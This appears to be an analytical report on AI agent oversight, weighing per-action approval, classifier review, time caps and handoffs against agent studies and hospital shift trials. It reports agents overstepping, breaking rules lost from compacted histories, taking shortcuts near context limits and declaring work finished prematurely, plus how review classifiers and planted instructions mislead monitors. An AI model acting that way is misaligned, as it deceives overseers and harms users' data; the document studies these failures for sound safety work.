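Approving a plan does not make every action under it safe. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent uses the same command to carry out a harmless-sounding plan to "remove the build files and recompile." In one, the command deletes only files that the agent can regenerate, but in the other, a project file that the command relies on makes it delete the source code and its entire history. Someone who has read only the plan and the command cannot tell which will happen.

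### What experienced users do

Usage data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) give mixed evidence on whether people become more passive with experience, as we would expect if approval prompts taught them only to click "approve". Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 5% for new users.

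Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong.

The same figures are consistent with weaker oversight. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. Experienced users also see fewer approval prompts, so they may interrupt the agent where a newcomer would refuse a request. Many interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

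The survey by Wu and colleagues counts against the more favourable reading. If people who grant more autonomy were watching in some other way, they should use more safeguards or look harder at the requests they still receive. The survey compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with carelessness about seven kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review. The survey found no link between autonomy and the use of safeguards, and only 20% of developers said they log or audit what their agents do. These are developers' own accounts, though, and the survey did not measure how closely people watch an agent while it runs.

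A user can interrupt an agent to stop a mistaken approach that takes ten minutes to unfold. Interrupting is much less useful against a command that deletes a database in a second, because the user sees the command only once it is running. An experienced user who watches closely may therefore be better protected than a newcomer against slow errors but less protected against fast ones.

### Automated review as a substitute

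One way to avoid reviewer fatigue is to have a second model review the actions. Auto mode, which does this, far outperformed the testers in Anthropic's experiment. A cap backfires if it replaces a better automatic check with a requirement that people approve each action themselves.

The classifier works in two stages. In Anthropic's tests, a quick first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The second stage, which rechecks flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If a person replaced the second stage, they would see about 17 requests in a day of 200 actions, fewer than the capacity of 25 in the worked example. A perfect reviewer would stop about 93% of the dangerous actions, compared with 83% for the two-stage classifier. A reviewer only as attentive as the testers were at their freshest would stop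 about 16%. These estimates are rough because the test set contained only 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped.

Anthropic's data from ordinary use are weaker evidence. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, but the company does not say how often its safety systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged 100 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, the harm would come to 6.3 sessions per 1,000 under manual approval and 7.2 under auto mode. Auto mode would have the higher rate whenever its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged.

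Differences between the users could bias the comparison in either direction. People working on live systems might keep manual approval because their work is dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Or cautious people might choose it, which would make it look better than it is. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

*Shall We Approve?* reports a test of auto mode from outside Anthropic. Wu, Chen and colleagues gave agents 682 programming tasks in which the obvious way of carrying out the request could cause harm. Of these tasks, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step, and 14.8% with auto mode. On a second set of 102 tasks, which hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 71.6% and 62.7%. The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models, so these figures do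 not describe the product as Anthropic deploys it. But they suggest that automated review can share a weakness with human review, because both judge the wording of a command when the danger may lie in the code it runs.

The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a reviewing model what changed. If the reviewing model objects, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper reduced harm to 6.7% on the first set of tasks and 7.8% on the second. To check for false alarms, the researchers paired each task in the second set with a harmless version that used the same command. The reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it wasn't shown what changed, and 1.0% when it was. The researchers designed both Caper and the second set of tasks and ran each task only once, so independent tests may find smaller gains. Caper cannot undo anything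 that leaves the isolated copy, such as a message to an outside server.

In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. A user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) without intending to let it overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the approval request knows whether they meant to allow the action, but the classifier has to guess.

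### Whether to require approval of every action

Anthropic argues that it is too early for regulators to prescribe how people should supervise agents. It says a requirement to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company wants rules to focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. It notes that experienced users move away from approving individual actions, and estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible.

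Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the agents, and customers can give them more work if the agents do not have to stop. When it announced auto mode as the default, Anthropic reported that business users who adopted it submit about 25% more pull requests, and it promoted the setting as a way to leave new models running for hours. Its argument also has a gap, since users may abandon a protective practice simply because it is tedious. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

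The best argument for a mandate is that a model reviewing an agent can't always know what the user wants. Wang and colleagues argue that instructions to agents are too imprecise for another model to judge every action against them, and that some of the missing information exists only in the user's head. They add that an attacker who can mislead the agent with planted instructions may also be able to mislead the model that reviews it. When users approve an action themselves, they state their intention directly, so no model has to infer it.

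Yan's experiment also supports this position, since requiring approval for each action blocked more overreach than writing rules in advance. A mandate would be practical to enforce, because an inspector can more easily verify that an agent stops for approval than that somebody was ready to intervene. Developers can keep the stops even as agents become more capable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision.

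Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice. As of April 2026, all 21 production systems they examined kept people involved in security decisions. This evidence is weaker now that Anthropic has made a classifier the default reviewer on several of its plans. The researchers say that repeated prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", and they want automated filters to handle the clear cases so that people have to judge only the rest.

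This supports a narrower rule that requires a person to approve irreversible actions and lets software review the rest. If Anthropic's estimate of 0.8% held for the agent in the worked example, the reviewer would see one or two requests a day instead of 200. The estimate may not apply to that agent, because it comes from a model's classification of single actions across many products. The rule would also have to cover commands with hidden effects. For example, a build command that can erase a project's history looks reversible until the software runs it in isolation and shows the reviewer what the command deleted.

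## What is lost when an agent must stop and hand over its work

Suppose an agent is migrating a company's customer records from an old database table to a new one. It has to copy a million records in batches, convert their dates to a new format, check that the two tables match, switch the company's website to the new table and delete the old one. Its time limit expires after it has copied 600,000 records, so a person, a new session or another agent has to finish the job. This successor can see the code and both tables, but may lack much of what the first agent knew.

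| What the successor may lack | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reasons for changes | The first agent left out 2,000 duplicate records on purpose. The successor takes this for a mistake and copies them, so some customers pay twice |
| Failed attempts | Large batches froze the website, so the agent switched to small ones. The successor tries large batches again |
| Test results | The date conversion failed on the oldest records. The successor deletes the old table, which held the only correct dates |
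| Standing rules | An hour earlier, the user told the agent to delete nothing until a backup had finished. The successor never sees that message |
| Which steps are half done | The successor assumes that the copying is complete and switches the website to a table with 400,000 customers missing |

If a successor notices the gap and works out the answer again, only time is lost, which does not count as backfiring. A stop can also prevent harmful errors. If the first agent had mistaken the live database for a test copy, a successor starting afresh might notice the mistake.

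### Stopping at a boundary or on the clock

An agent migrating a company's data from one database table to another can stop safely at certain points, such as before copying begins or after the two tables match. If it stops between those points, it leaves the data in a mixed state that only the agent fully understands. Databases can group changes into a transaction, so that either all take effect or none do, and stopping partway leaves the data unchanged. But a transaction usually cannot cover a job that also changes a running website or sends messages to customers.

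A time limit can stop an agent when it isn't at a safe stopping place. According to a summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, Anthropic found that agents that attempted too much at once ran out of context halfway and left broken code with no explanation. Later sessions sometimes saw the progress and wrongly declared the project finished. The article recommends that each session make a small amount of progress and leave clear records for the next, which in effect creates more safe places to stop.

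A simple model shows how the length of a cap matters. Let *T* be the number of hours between stops. Faults such as data leaks last *T*/2 hours on average, as in the earlier example. Let *g* be the number of such faults per hour of work, multiplied by the harm that each does per hour. Let *u* be the share of working time in which the system is half changed, and *b* the average harm from stopping at such a moment. Then

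harm per hour of work ≈ *gT*/2 + *ub*/*T*.

Shorter intervals reduce the first term but increase the second. Suppose *g* = 0.1, *u* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.2, in invented units of harm. Hourly stops give about 0.10 units of harm per hour, stops every 15 minutes or every four hours give about 0.21, and an eight-hour job with no stops gives 0.40. With these figures, a cap causes more harm than no cap only if it forces stops less than about eight minutes apart.

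If the agent stops only at safe points, or leaves notes good enough that its successor loses nothing, *b* falls to zero and shorter intervals never increase harm. The model also depends on somebody noticing the fault at each stop. If reviewers were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, stopping would prevent less harm, so longer caps could backfire too.

### What a written record saves

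*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much work successors have to repeat. It used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software with tests that check whether a fix works. Each task would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours.

A Qwen model started every task. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the program and after its first test result. In the 31 tasks where it made another edit after a failed test, they also interrupted it at that point. This produced 181 handoff points. At each one, they froze the files and gave the unfinished task to three successor models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Devstral families.

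Every successor received the original task and the files. Each handoff was run four times, once with nothing added and once each with a full log of the first agent's actions, a free-form summary, and structured notes with fixed headings, for a total of 2,172 takeover runs. The researchers measured the number of agent events (model actions and tool results) and the share of tasks that passed the official tests.

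| Successor | Files only | Full log | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 41 events, 52.5% | 53 events, 51.4% | 55 events, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% | 33 events, 44.2% | 39 events, 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% solved | 73 events, 49.2% | 123 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Compared with files alone, the records cut the median number of events by 20% to 59%. They had less effect on the number of tasks solved. The full log produced a statistically significant gain for all three successors, but the notes did so only for Devstral. With notes, Qwen and Gemma gained one to five percentage points, which could be due to chance.

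Agents that took over without a record of the first agent's work struggled most when the handover came after a failed test. They could see that a file had changed, but not why the first agent had changed it or what it had tested. Taking over at that point, Devstral solved 19.4% of tasks with the files alone and 38.7% with the full log.

A successor that doesn't know a job is finished can evidently damage good work, which bears more directly on safety. In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the first agent had already repaired the fault, so the successor only had to leave the repair intact. Successors with files alone ended with a failing program in 24 of 183 such runs (13%), compared with seven to nine runs (4% to 5%) for successors with any of the three records.

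This still doesn't show that interruptions cause harm, because KC and Budathoki compared kinds of handover with one another, not with an uninterrupted run. An uninterrupted agent might also have spoiled its own repair. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) has a similar limitation, since it compares different receiving models at a fixed handoff point.

The interruptions also came just after an edit or a test result, when a handover is easier than it would be partway through copying a table. The models were mid-sized open ones with 24 to 31 billion parameters, and stronger models may reconstruct lost information more reliably. All the successors were models, so the experiment cannot show how well a person would take over.

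### Rules that disappear from summaries

If the successor in the migration never learns that it must wait for the backup, it may delete data that nobody can restore. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents forget such rules when software compacts their history. Each test gave the agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of harmless work, and finally a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked whether the agent's next command would have broken the rule, but no command ran.

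Chen gave nine such tasks to seven models. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After the history was compacted once, they broke one in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When the models were never given a rule, they did what it would have forbidden in 47% of runs.

The violations depended on whether the rule was still in the summary. Three other models judged by majority vote whether it had survived in 81 of the compacted histories. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 cases where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not. Chen also edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. The model violated the rule 60% of the time when a summary omitted it. The violations stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, which is good evidence that its absence had caused them.

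Violations were most common for rules specific to one organisation, where they rose to 50%, compared with 6% for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. The instruction to wait for a backup is this kind of rule, because deleting an old table is a normal part of a migration.

Chen's remedy is to pin the rule. The software keeps the rule's exact wording outside the summary and puts it back after every compaction. Violations then returned to 0% for all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Pinning did not make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions.

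The 30% figure probably exaggerates the risk in products that allow longer summaries. Chen deliberately set a tight word limit, and violations rose from 7% to 28% as the limit fell from 300 words to 15. There were no extra violations when the rules were in the system message, a set of standing instructions that many products exclude from compaction. But a user who adds a rule halfway through a job usually types it into the conversation, where compaction can remove it.

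### Long runs lose information too

Chen's experiment tested compaction, which agents need most when nobody stops them. It is therefore not clearly evidence against forced handoffs, even though a note for a successor is also a summary that may omit a rule.

A cap can make rules more or less likely to survive, depending on where the user stated them. Suppose the migration takes eight hours and fills the context window three times. An uncapped agent would compact its history twice, while an hourly cap would cause seven handoffs. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a rule, the rule survives two compactions 81% of the time and seven handoffs only 48% of the time.

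Suppose instead that the rule was in the original instructions, and that every new session receives those instructions in full, as KC and Budathoki's successor agents did. The rule then survives all seven handoffs. In the uncapped run, compaction may summarise the original instructions along with everything else, in which case the rule's chance of surviving is still 81%. The cap therefore makes the agent more likely to keep rules from the original instructions, but less likely to keep rules the user added later. If the whole job fits in one context window, the uncapped agent keeps both kinds.

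Chen found that losses accumulate, with violations reaching 78% after four rounds of compaction. An agent that runs for days without a cap could go through many more rounds.

Compressing an agent's history also slows its work. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), agents with a limit of 24 turns completed 83% of their work with a full history, but 66% when software compressed the history to a tenth of its size. The agents with compressed histories used some of their turns to find information again.

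When a summary omits information the agent needs, a tight limit on steps can make the task fail. In one case in *CompAct-Bench* (2026), the answer to a research question was already in the agent's search results, next to some spam. Of 12 summaries, nine left the answer out and three mentioned it only as an example of spam. The agents repeated their searches and ran out of their three permitted actions, some just as the real source came up. A cap on steps is therefore more likely to leave work unfinished if the agent has recently compacted its history into a summary.

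### What gets lost when one agent briefs another

Agents also hand work to each other when nothing forces them to stop. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) tested models on building AI agents for business tasks such as reviewing contracts. In the researchers' own system, a coordinating agent interviewed a simulated customer and then delegated the programming to a coding agent, which saw only the coordinator's written instructions.

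One easily traced loss was the name of the field under which files reached the finished product. If the coding agent never learned the name, the product could not open the files. The researchers found that in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the coordinator knew the name but did not pass it on. They call this a lower bound because they did not count cases in which the coordinator mentioned the name only after the code was written. Only 126 of the builds needed the field, and the loss rate among those was 23%.

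In one case, a product meant to find violations in contracts never received the contract. A company that relied on it would have had a safeguard that did not work. Across the contract-review task, products with this fault scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others.

These coordinators left out an essential detail even though no time limit cut them off, so a hurried handoff could well do worse. But the strongest models largely avoided the problem. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name in 18 builds each, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight of 18. Srivastava and colleagues expect to prevent this particular loss by giving the coding agent the specification as a file, so that no agent has to paraphrase it.

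### Whether agents rush when a limit is near

A cap could also affect the work done before the stop. An agent that expects to run out of time might skip the check that the two tables match, or report the migration as finished when it isn't. Developers have seen similar behaviour in agents near the end of their context windows and call it "context anxiety".

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was almost full, even if it had plenty of room. Anthropic also saw the model finish early and found that compaction alone did not solve the problem, so it had to give the work to a fresh session, which made the system slower and more complicated. Both companies were reporting on their own products rather than running controlled experiments, but they observed the behaviour independently.

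Experiments suggest that misjudgement is part of the cause. In *Lost in Context* (2026), models that gave up for fear of running out of space overestimated the tokens they would need by about 24%, while models that went ahead underestimated them by 19%. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) found that an Opus model allowed to compact its own history first did so with a median of 16% of its allowance in use. When told to wait until 85%, it almost never compacted, so a plain instruction can change this behaviour considerably.

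Agents sometimes stop early even when no limit forces them to. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that could check their remaining time and money whenever they liked. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing program had rejected its paper again, so removing a cap would not have made that agent more thorough.

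The tendency may also fade as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the fresh sessions the company built for Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a design that can become outdated. Nearly all the evidence concerns limits on text, and a safety rule that stops an agent after an hour might affect it differently. If the agent doesn't know about the rule, it has no reason to rush.

However, an agent can't prepare to stop if the limit is secret. A compromise is to warn the agent shortly before the limit and then allow only closing steps, such as finishing the current batch, undoing it or writing notes. The agent would have less to gain from rushing because it would know it could leave the unfinished job in good order.

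A stop may also distract an agent that later resumes its own work. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), a test of voice assistants, users interrupted assistants that were reporting results. The assistants returned to the unfinished report 74% of the time after a simple pause, but only 49% of the time after a question, which they always answered. Spoken reports differ greatly from database work, but the result suggests that a reviewer who asks a question at a checkpoint should also remind the agent what it was doing.

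### The case for a fresh start

Some researchers end sessions on purpose because they think it improves the work. Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues argue in *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) that a model uses its context less evenly as the history grows. Their system, Engram, uses a series of agents. Each tries out ideas, stores its code and results in an archive, and adds its main findings to a short research digest. The next agent starts with an empty context window and looks up whatever it needs.

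They tested Engram on finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud computing regions. The figures below are the average cost of the best plan each arrangement found, so lower is better.

| Arrangement | Average cost of the plan |
|---|---|
| One agent with a growing history | $902 |
| One agent with a summarised history | $765 |
| Fresh agents that inherit only the best code | $700 |
| Fresh agents with the archive and digest | about $662 |

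Fresh agents did better than one continuous agent even when they inherited only code. About $200 of the roughly $240 total saving came with the switch to fresh agents, and the archive and digest accounted for the rest. This is compatible with *Handoff Debt*, where successors with only files did worse than successors with records. Good notes can improve a handoff even if a handoff without them already beats a long, cluttered session.

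For the migration, though, this comparison is too favourable to handoffs. Engram's agents decide when to finish, so they stop at natural boundaries. They work in a simulator, where a bad idea does no damage and no real data is left half moved. The score measures the quality of the plan, not the harm done while finding it. The researchers also used o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and newer models may cope better with long histories.

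Engram refutes the claim that handoffs always make work worse. An organisation that wants short sessions for safety may even get better results from them if its agents can choose where to stop and leave good notes.

### How to make a forced stop safer

The most useful notes contain what a successor cannot recover from the files. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, software filled in the facts it could read from the log, such as the changed files, the last test command and its result. A model added what the first agent had understood, which failures it had seen, what remained uncertain, which changes might need undoing and what to do next. For the migration, the software should also record the last batch copied and whether the backup had finished.

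Even if the agent stops abruptly, a model can write these notes from the log afterward, as happened in the experiment. It also helps if each step is safe to repeat. For example, if the copying program skips records that are already in the new table, a successor who is unsure where the first agent stopped can run it again.

Notes can also mislead. KC and Budathoki found that some successors trusted a note's wrong interpretation and continued with an unproductive approach. In other cases, a short note summarized the work but left out the exact test command or a warning. Gemma solved slightly fewer unfinished tasks with notes than with files alone. The researchers therefore told every successor to treat notes as evidence and check important claims.

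Rules need different treatment, because a successor can't verify a rule by inspecting the database. Pinning keeps the wording intact, but somebody first has to identify the sentence that states the rule. That is harder if the user only implied the rule, perhaps by mentioning that the accounts team still uses the old table. Chen's method does not cover implied rules.

### A test of capped against uncapped work

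To find out whether forced handoffs backfire, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without a cap, much as medical researchers have compared hospital shifts with more or fewer handovers between doctors. The tasks should involve realistic copies of live systems, with data the agent can lose and rules it can break. Some should be long enough for the uncapped agent to compact its history several times, because compaction is the main way long runs lose information.

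The researchers would randomly assign each run to one of three conditions: no cap, a stop as soon as time runs out, or a stop at the next safe point after that. In both capped conditions, half the successors would receive only the files, and the other half would also receive structured notes and pinned rules. Some successors should be people. The agents would get the same total working time in every condition, so that a cap could not look safer just because less work got done.

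The experiment would score task completion, lost or corrupted data, broken rules and false reports that the work was finished. A few tasks should begin with a hidden fault, such as a slow data leak, which a successor could notice and stop. Without such faults, the experiment would measure the errors that handoffs cause but not the harm they prevent.

Serious harm may be rare, so the experiment would have to be large. If harm occurred in 4% of uncapped runs and a cap cut that to 2%, researchers would need about 1,100 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An experiment of this size is feasible, at least when the successor is a model, since KC and Budathoki completed 2,172 runs with models on their own machines.

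## What trials of shorter hospital shifts show about caps and handovers

Hospitals have tested a similar cap on doctors by limiting how long they can work without stopping. Patients still need care when a shift ends, so a colleague has to take over, and shorter shifts tend to mean more handovers. Researchers have randomly assigned doctors and hospitals to longer or shorter shifts and compared the errors and deaths that followed.

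The doctors in these trials were residents, who have qualified but are still training in a speciality. First-year residents are called interns. In the United States, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education limits residents' hours. It banned shifts of more than 16 hours for interns in 2011, then allowed shifts of 24 to 28 hours again in 2017.

### A cap that reduced errors

Christopher Landrigan and colleagues ran the earliest of the trials, *Effect of reducing interns' work hours on serious medical errors* (2004), in intensive care units. Twenty interns worked under both a traditional schedule, in which every other shift lasted 24 hours or more, and an alternative that capped shifts at 16 hours. Each week on the capped schedule, they worked 19.5 fewer hours and slept 5.8 hours more, according to Soon's *Why Do the Doctor Duty-Hour Trials Disagree?* (2026), a review by a scheduling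 company. Observers watched the interns continuously, and two doctors who did not know which schedule an intern was on rated each incident.

The interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days (one patient in the unit for one day) on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the shorter one. Serious diagnostic errors fell most steeply, from 18.6 to 3.3. Errors by everyone else in the units stayed at about 57 or 58 per 1,000 patient-days, so the interns had not simply passed their mistakes on to colleagues.

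A "serious" error in this trial could be a near miss that hurt nobody. Osborne and Parshuram (2014), in *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety*, point out that harmful errors were about equally common on both schedules, at 38.5 and 38.6 per 1,000 patient-days. They take this to suggest that tiredness affects patients less than people assume. But those rates amount to only about 85 harmful errors in the whole trial, so the trial could easily have missed a reduction of a fifth.

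### What the larger trials could rule out

Two later trials covered far more patients but measured only outcomes that appear in hospital records. *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (2016), known as FIRST, assigned 117 American surgical training programmes to either the standard limits or flexible rules that waived the limits on shift length and the required time off between shifts. According to Soon, 9.1% of patients died or had serious complications under the flexible rules, compared with 9.0% under the standard limits. Residents under the standard limits were much more likely to report handing over patients with active problems (46.3% compared with 32.0%). The cap evidently disrupted care more often, but any harm this did was too small to detect in the rate of deaths and serious complications.

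The iCOMPARE trial did the same for internal medicine. It assigned 63 programmes to standard or flexible hours for a year and measured how many patients died within 30 days (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019, *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*). The trial used a non-inferiority design, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse a result they would tolerate, called the margin, and then check whether the data rule out anything beyond it. By contrast, an ordinary trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one.

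The margin in iCOMPARE was one percentage point. Mortality fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones, so the standard programmes improved by 0.4 points more. Allowing for chance, the true gap could have been as large as 0.93 points, just under the margin. Flexible hours therefore passed on mortality, but they did not pass on readmission within 30 days or unusually long hospital stays.

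Hopkins and Secrest (2019), in *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, object that the margin was too wide and calculate that it corresponds to 2,646 additional deaths in the trial. The margin looks even wider if medical error causes only a small share of deaths, because a doctor's hours are most likely to affect deaths from error. For example, if error killed 3% of these patients (an invented figure), an extra percentage point would increase such deaths by a third. Hopkins and Secrest also doubt that the trial compared very different schedules, because residents in both groups worked the same total hours and few programmes made much use of 28-hour shifts.

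Passing this test shows only that removing the limits was not much worse than keeping them. It does not show that the limits did harm, and the figures slightly favour the limits. If the uncertainty is symmetrical, the plausible range runs from about 0.1 points in favour of flexible hours to 0.9 points in favour of the limits.

Pooling more studies has not settled the matter. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, reviewed 108 studies, eight of them randomised. In the randomised trials that measured mortality, shorter shifts did not change it significantly (relative risk 1.02, where 1 means no effect). Across all study types, limits of 16 hours or less were associated with 16% lower odds of death. But most of those studies were observational, and many compared hospitals before and after a rule change. Osborne and Parshuram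 warn that hospital care was improving over the same years, including in hospitals without residents.

### A cap that increased errors

The best evidence that a cap can backfire comes from the ROSTERS trial. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, studied six children's intensive care units between 2013 and 2017. Each unit spent eight months on its usual schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, and eight months on day and night shifts of 16 hours or less, in random order. As in 2004, observers followed the residents around the clock, and doctors who did not know the schedule classified each incident. The researchers expected the shorter shifts to be safer. They believed that iCOMPARE had too little statistical power to reliably detect a real difference, and cited a letter on that trial by Landrigan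 and Czeisler.

| | Shifts of 24 hours or more | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours slept per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| All serious errors in the unit per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

On the shorter shifts, the residents slept more and did better on tests of attention, but they made serious errors more often. The rate was 53% higher after the researchers accounted for differences between hospitals and periods. The results varied widely between hospitals. Errors rose at three hospitals, by 51% at one and almost sixfold at another. Two hospitals saw no clear change, and at the sixth, errors fell by about three quarters.

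Landrigan and colleagues think that more handovers are unlikely to explain the result. The number of patients handed over each evening rose at all six hospitals, but only three became less safe. Handovers had also increased in the 2004 trial, when errors fell. This doesn't rule out handovers completely, since a doctor with too many patients may also hand them over badly. In that case, extra handovers would do harm only where doctors were already overloaded.

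The researchers suspect that workload explains the different results. In 2004 the units added a fourth resident while shifts were shorter, so each doctor had no more patients than before. In ROSTERS, patients per resident rose by 31%. Errors increased at the three hospitals where residents had started with the most patients, and fell at the one where they had started with the fewest.

When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the increase in errors disappeared, and in one analysis the shorter shifts appeared 46% safer. But the result depended heavily on how they modeled workload. The shorter shifts appeared 26% safer when the researchers divided workload into four bands, but 32% more dangerous when they used three. The researchers call the finding exploratory, and six hospitals are probably too few to support a firmer conclusion.

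Even if workload explains the whole increase in errors, the cap still backfired in the hospitals where errors rose, because workload rose as they eliminated long shifts. The researchers treat workload as a possible confounder, a separate factor that distorts a comparison, but a hospital that plans to shorten shifts without hiring anyone should count the extra workload as part of the cap's effect. The adjusted figure estimates what might happen if the hospital hired enough doctors to keep the workload constant. The 2004 trial roughly met that condition, and errors fell.

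### How much a better handover helps

Hospitals have also tried to lose less information at each handover. The best-known method is I-PASS, a checklist for the doctor who is leaving. It covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a to-do list, and what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points back. A study published in 2014 introduced it in nine training programmes. Medical errors fell by 23% and injuries from preventable errors by 30%, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. The study compared error rates before and after the change, so other improvements may account for part of the fall.

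*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) found no such benefit in a randomised trial at Vancouver General Hospital. The trial assigned 18 medical teams either to continue as usual or to adopt a structured handover. At night one doctor looked after all 100 or so patients on the wards, and the day teams could brief that doctor on only a few of them. The teams using the structured handover learned which patients to mention and what to say about them, and they had a fixed time and a quiet place for the briefing.

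The trained teams handed over more patients, 62.9 per 1,000 patient-nights compared with 46.9. Errors affected 4.8% of the patients they handed over and 4.1% of those in the other group. Only 20 patients were affected in total, so the results are compatible with anything from half as many errors with training to almost three times as many, and they don't contradict the I-PASS result. The trained teams also followed the method only loosely. They were supposed to hand over to the night doctor in person, but did so only about half the time.

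Improving a handover is easier than showing that patients benefit. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, checked 705 written handovers and found that they were still markedly more complete 18 months after the hospitals introduced I-PASS, but readmissions did not change significantly. Similarly, in KC and Budathoki's experiment, structured notes between AI agents saved successor agents a lot of work but had less effect on how many tasks those agents solved.

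One part of I-PASS would be simple to copy. Before it does anything else, a successor agent could restate the task, the standing rules and the unfinished steps, and software or a person could compare its answer with the log. This check would be useful because written notes alone don't show whether the successor has understood them.

### Which lessons apply to agents

Shorter shifts help doctors mainly by letting them sleep, but agents don't get tired. An agent's work can deteriorate as its context window fills, and a fresh session may then help, but this depends on how much text the agent has processed, not how long it has been running. Stopping an agent after an hour would not improve its work if its context window were still nearly empty. The fall in errors in 2004 is therefore no basis for predicting what a time limit would do for agents.

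The hospital trials also don't test the main benefit people expect from capping agents, which is that a person can check the work and catch mistakes. Hopkins and Secrest note that senior doctors, pharmacists and nurses check an intern's orders however long the shift is. The trials can therefore show some drawbacks of a cap, such as extra handovers and heavier workloads, but they provide little evidence about how much the checks added by a cap on agents would help.

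Handovers between agents can be more complete than handovers between doctors. A doctor going home can pass on only what they have time to say or write, but software can give the next agent the complete log if it fits in the context window.

A new doctor also brings different training and experience, and may question the first doctor's diagnosis. A new session of the same model has the same training as the old one, so if the first session mistook a live database for a test copy because of its misleading name, the second may well do the same. Handing over to a different model or a person would make a second opinion more likely, but the successor might need more explanation.

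The lesson about workload largely applies to agents too, but here a cap can easily overload the people who review the agents' work. It need not overload the agents themselves, because a company can start as many new sessions as it can pay for. Suppose two people oversee ten agents that each stop every four hours in an eight-hour day. Each person handles 10 stops and, with two hours a day for reviewing, can spend 12 minutes on each. If the company shortens the limit to one hour and hires nobody, each person handles 40 stops and has three minutes for each. Some reviews would be shorter anyway because there is less new work to check, but the reviewer still has to work out what the agent was doing each time.

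Residents in the ROSTERS trial were better rested but still made more errors. A company could likewise give its reviewers regular breaks and find that they miss more because each has too many agents to follow. Before shortening a limit, the company should work out how many extra stops this will create and who will have time to review them.

The trials are also evidence that more handovers don't necessarily make work less safe. In the 2004 trial, errors fell even though handovers increased, which shows that handover losses can be small enough for another benefit to outweigh them. Because that benefit came from rest, the trial can't show that a cap on agents would do more good than harm.

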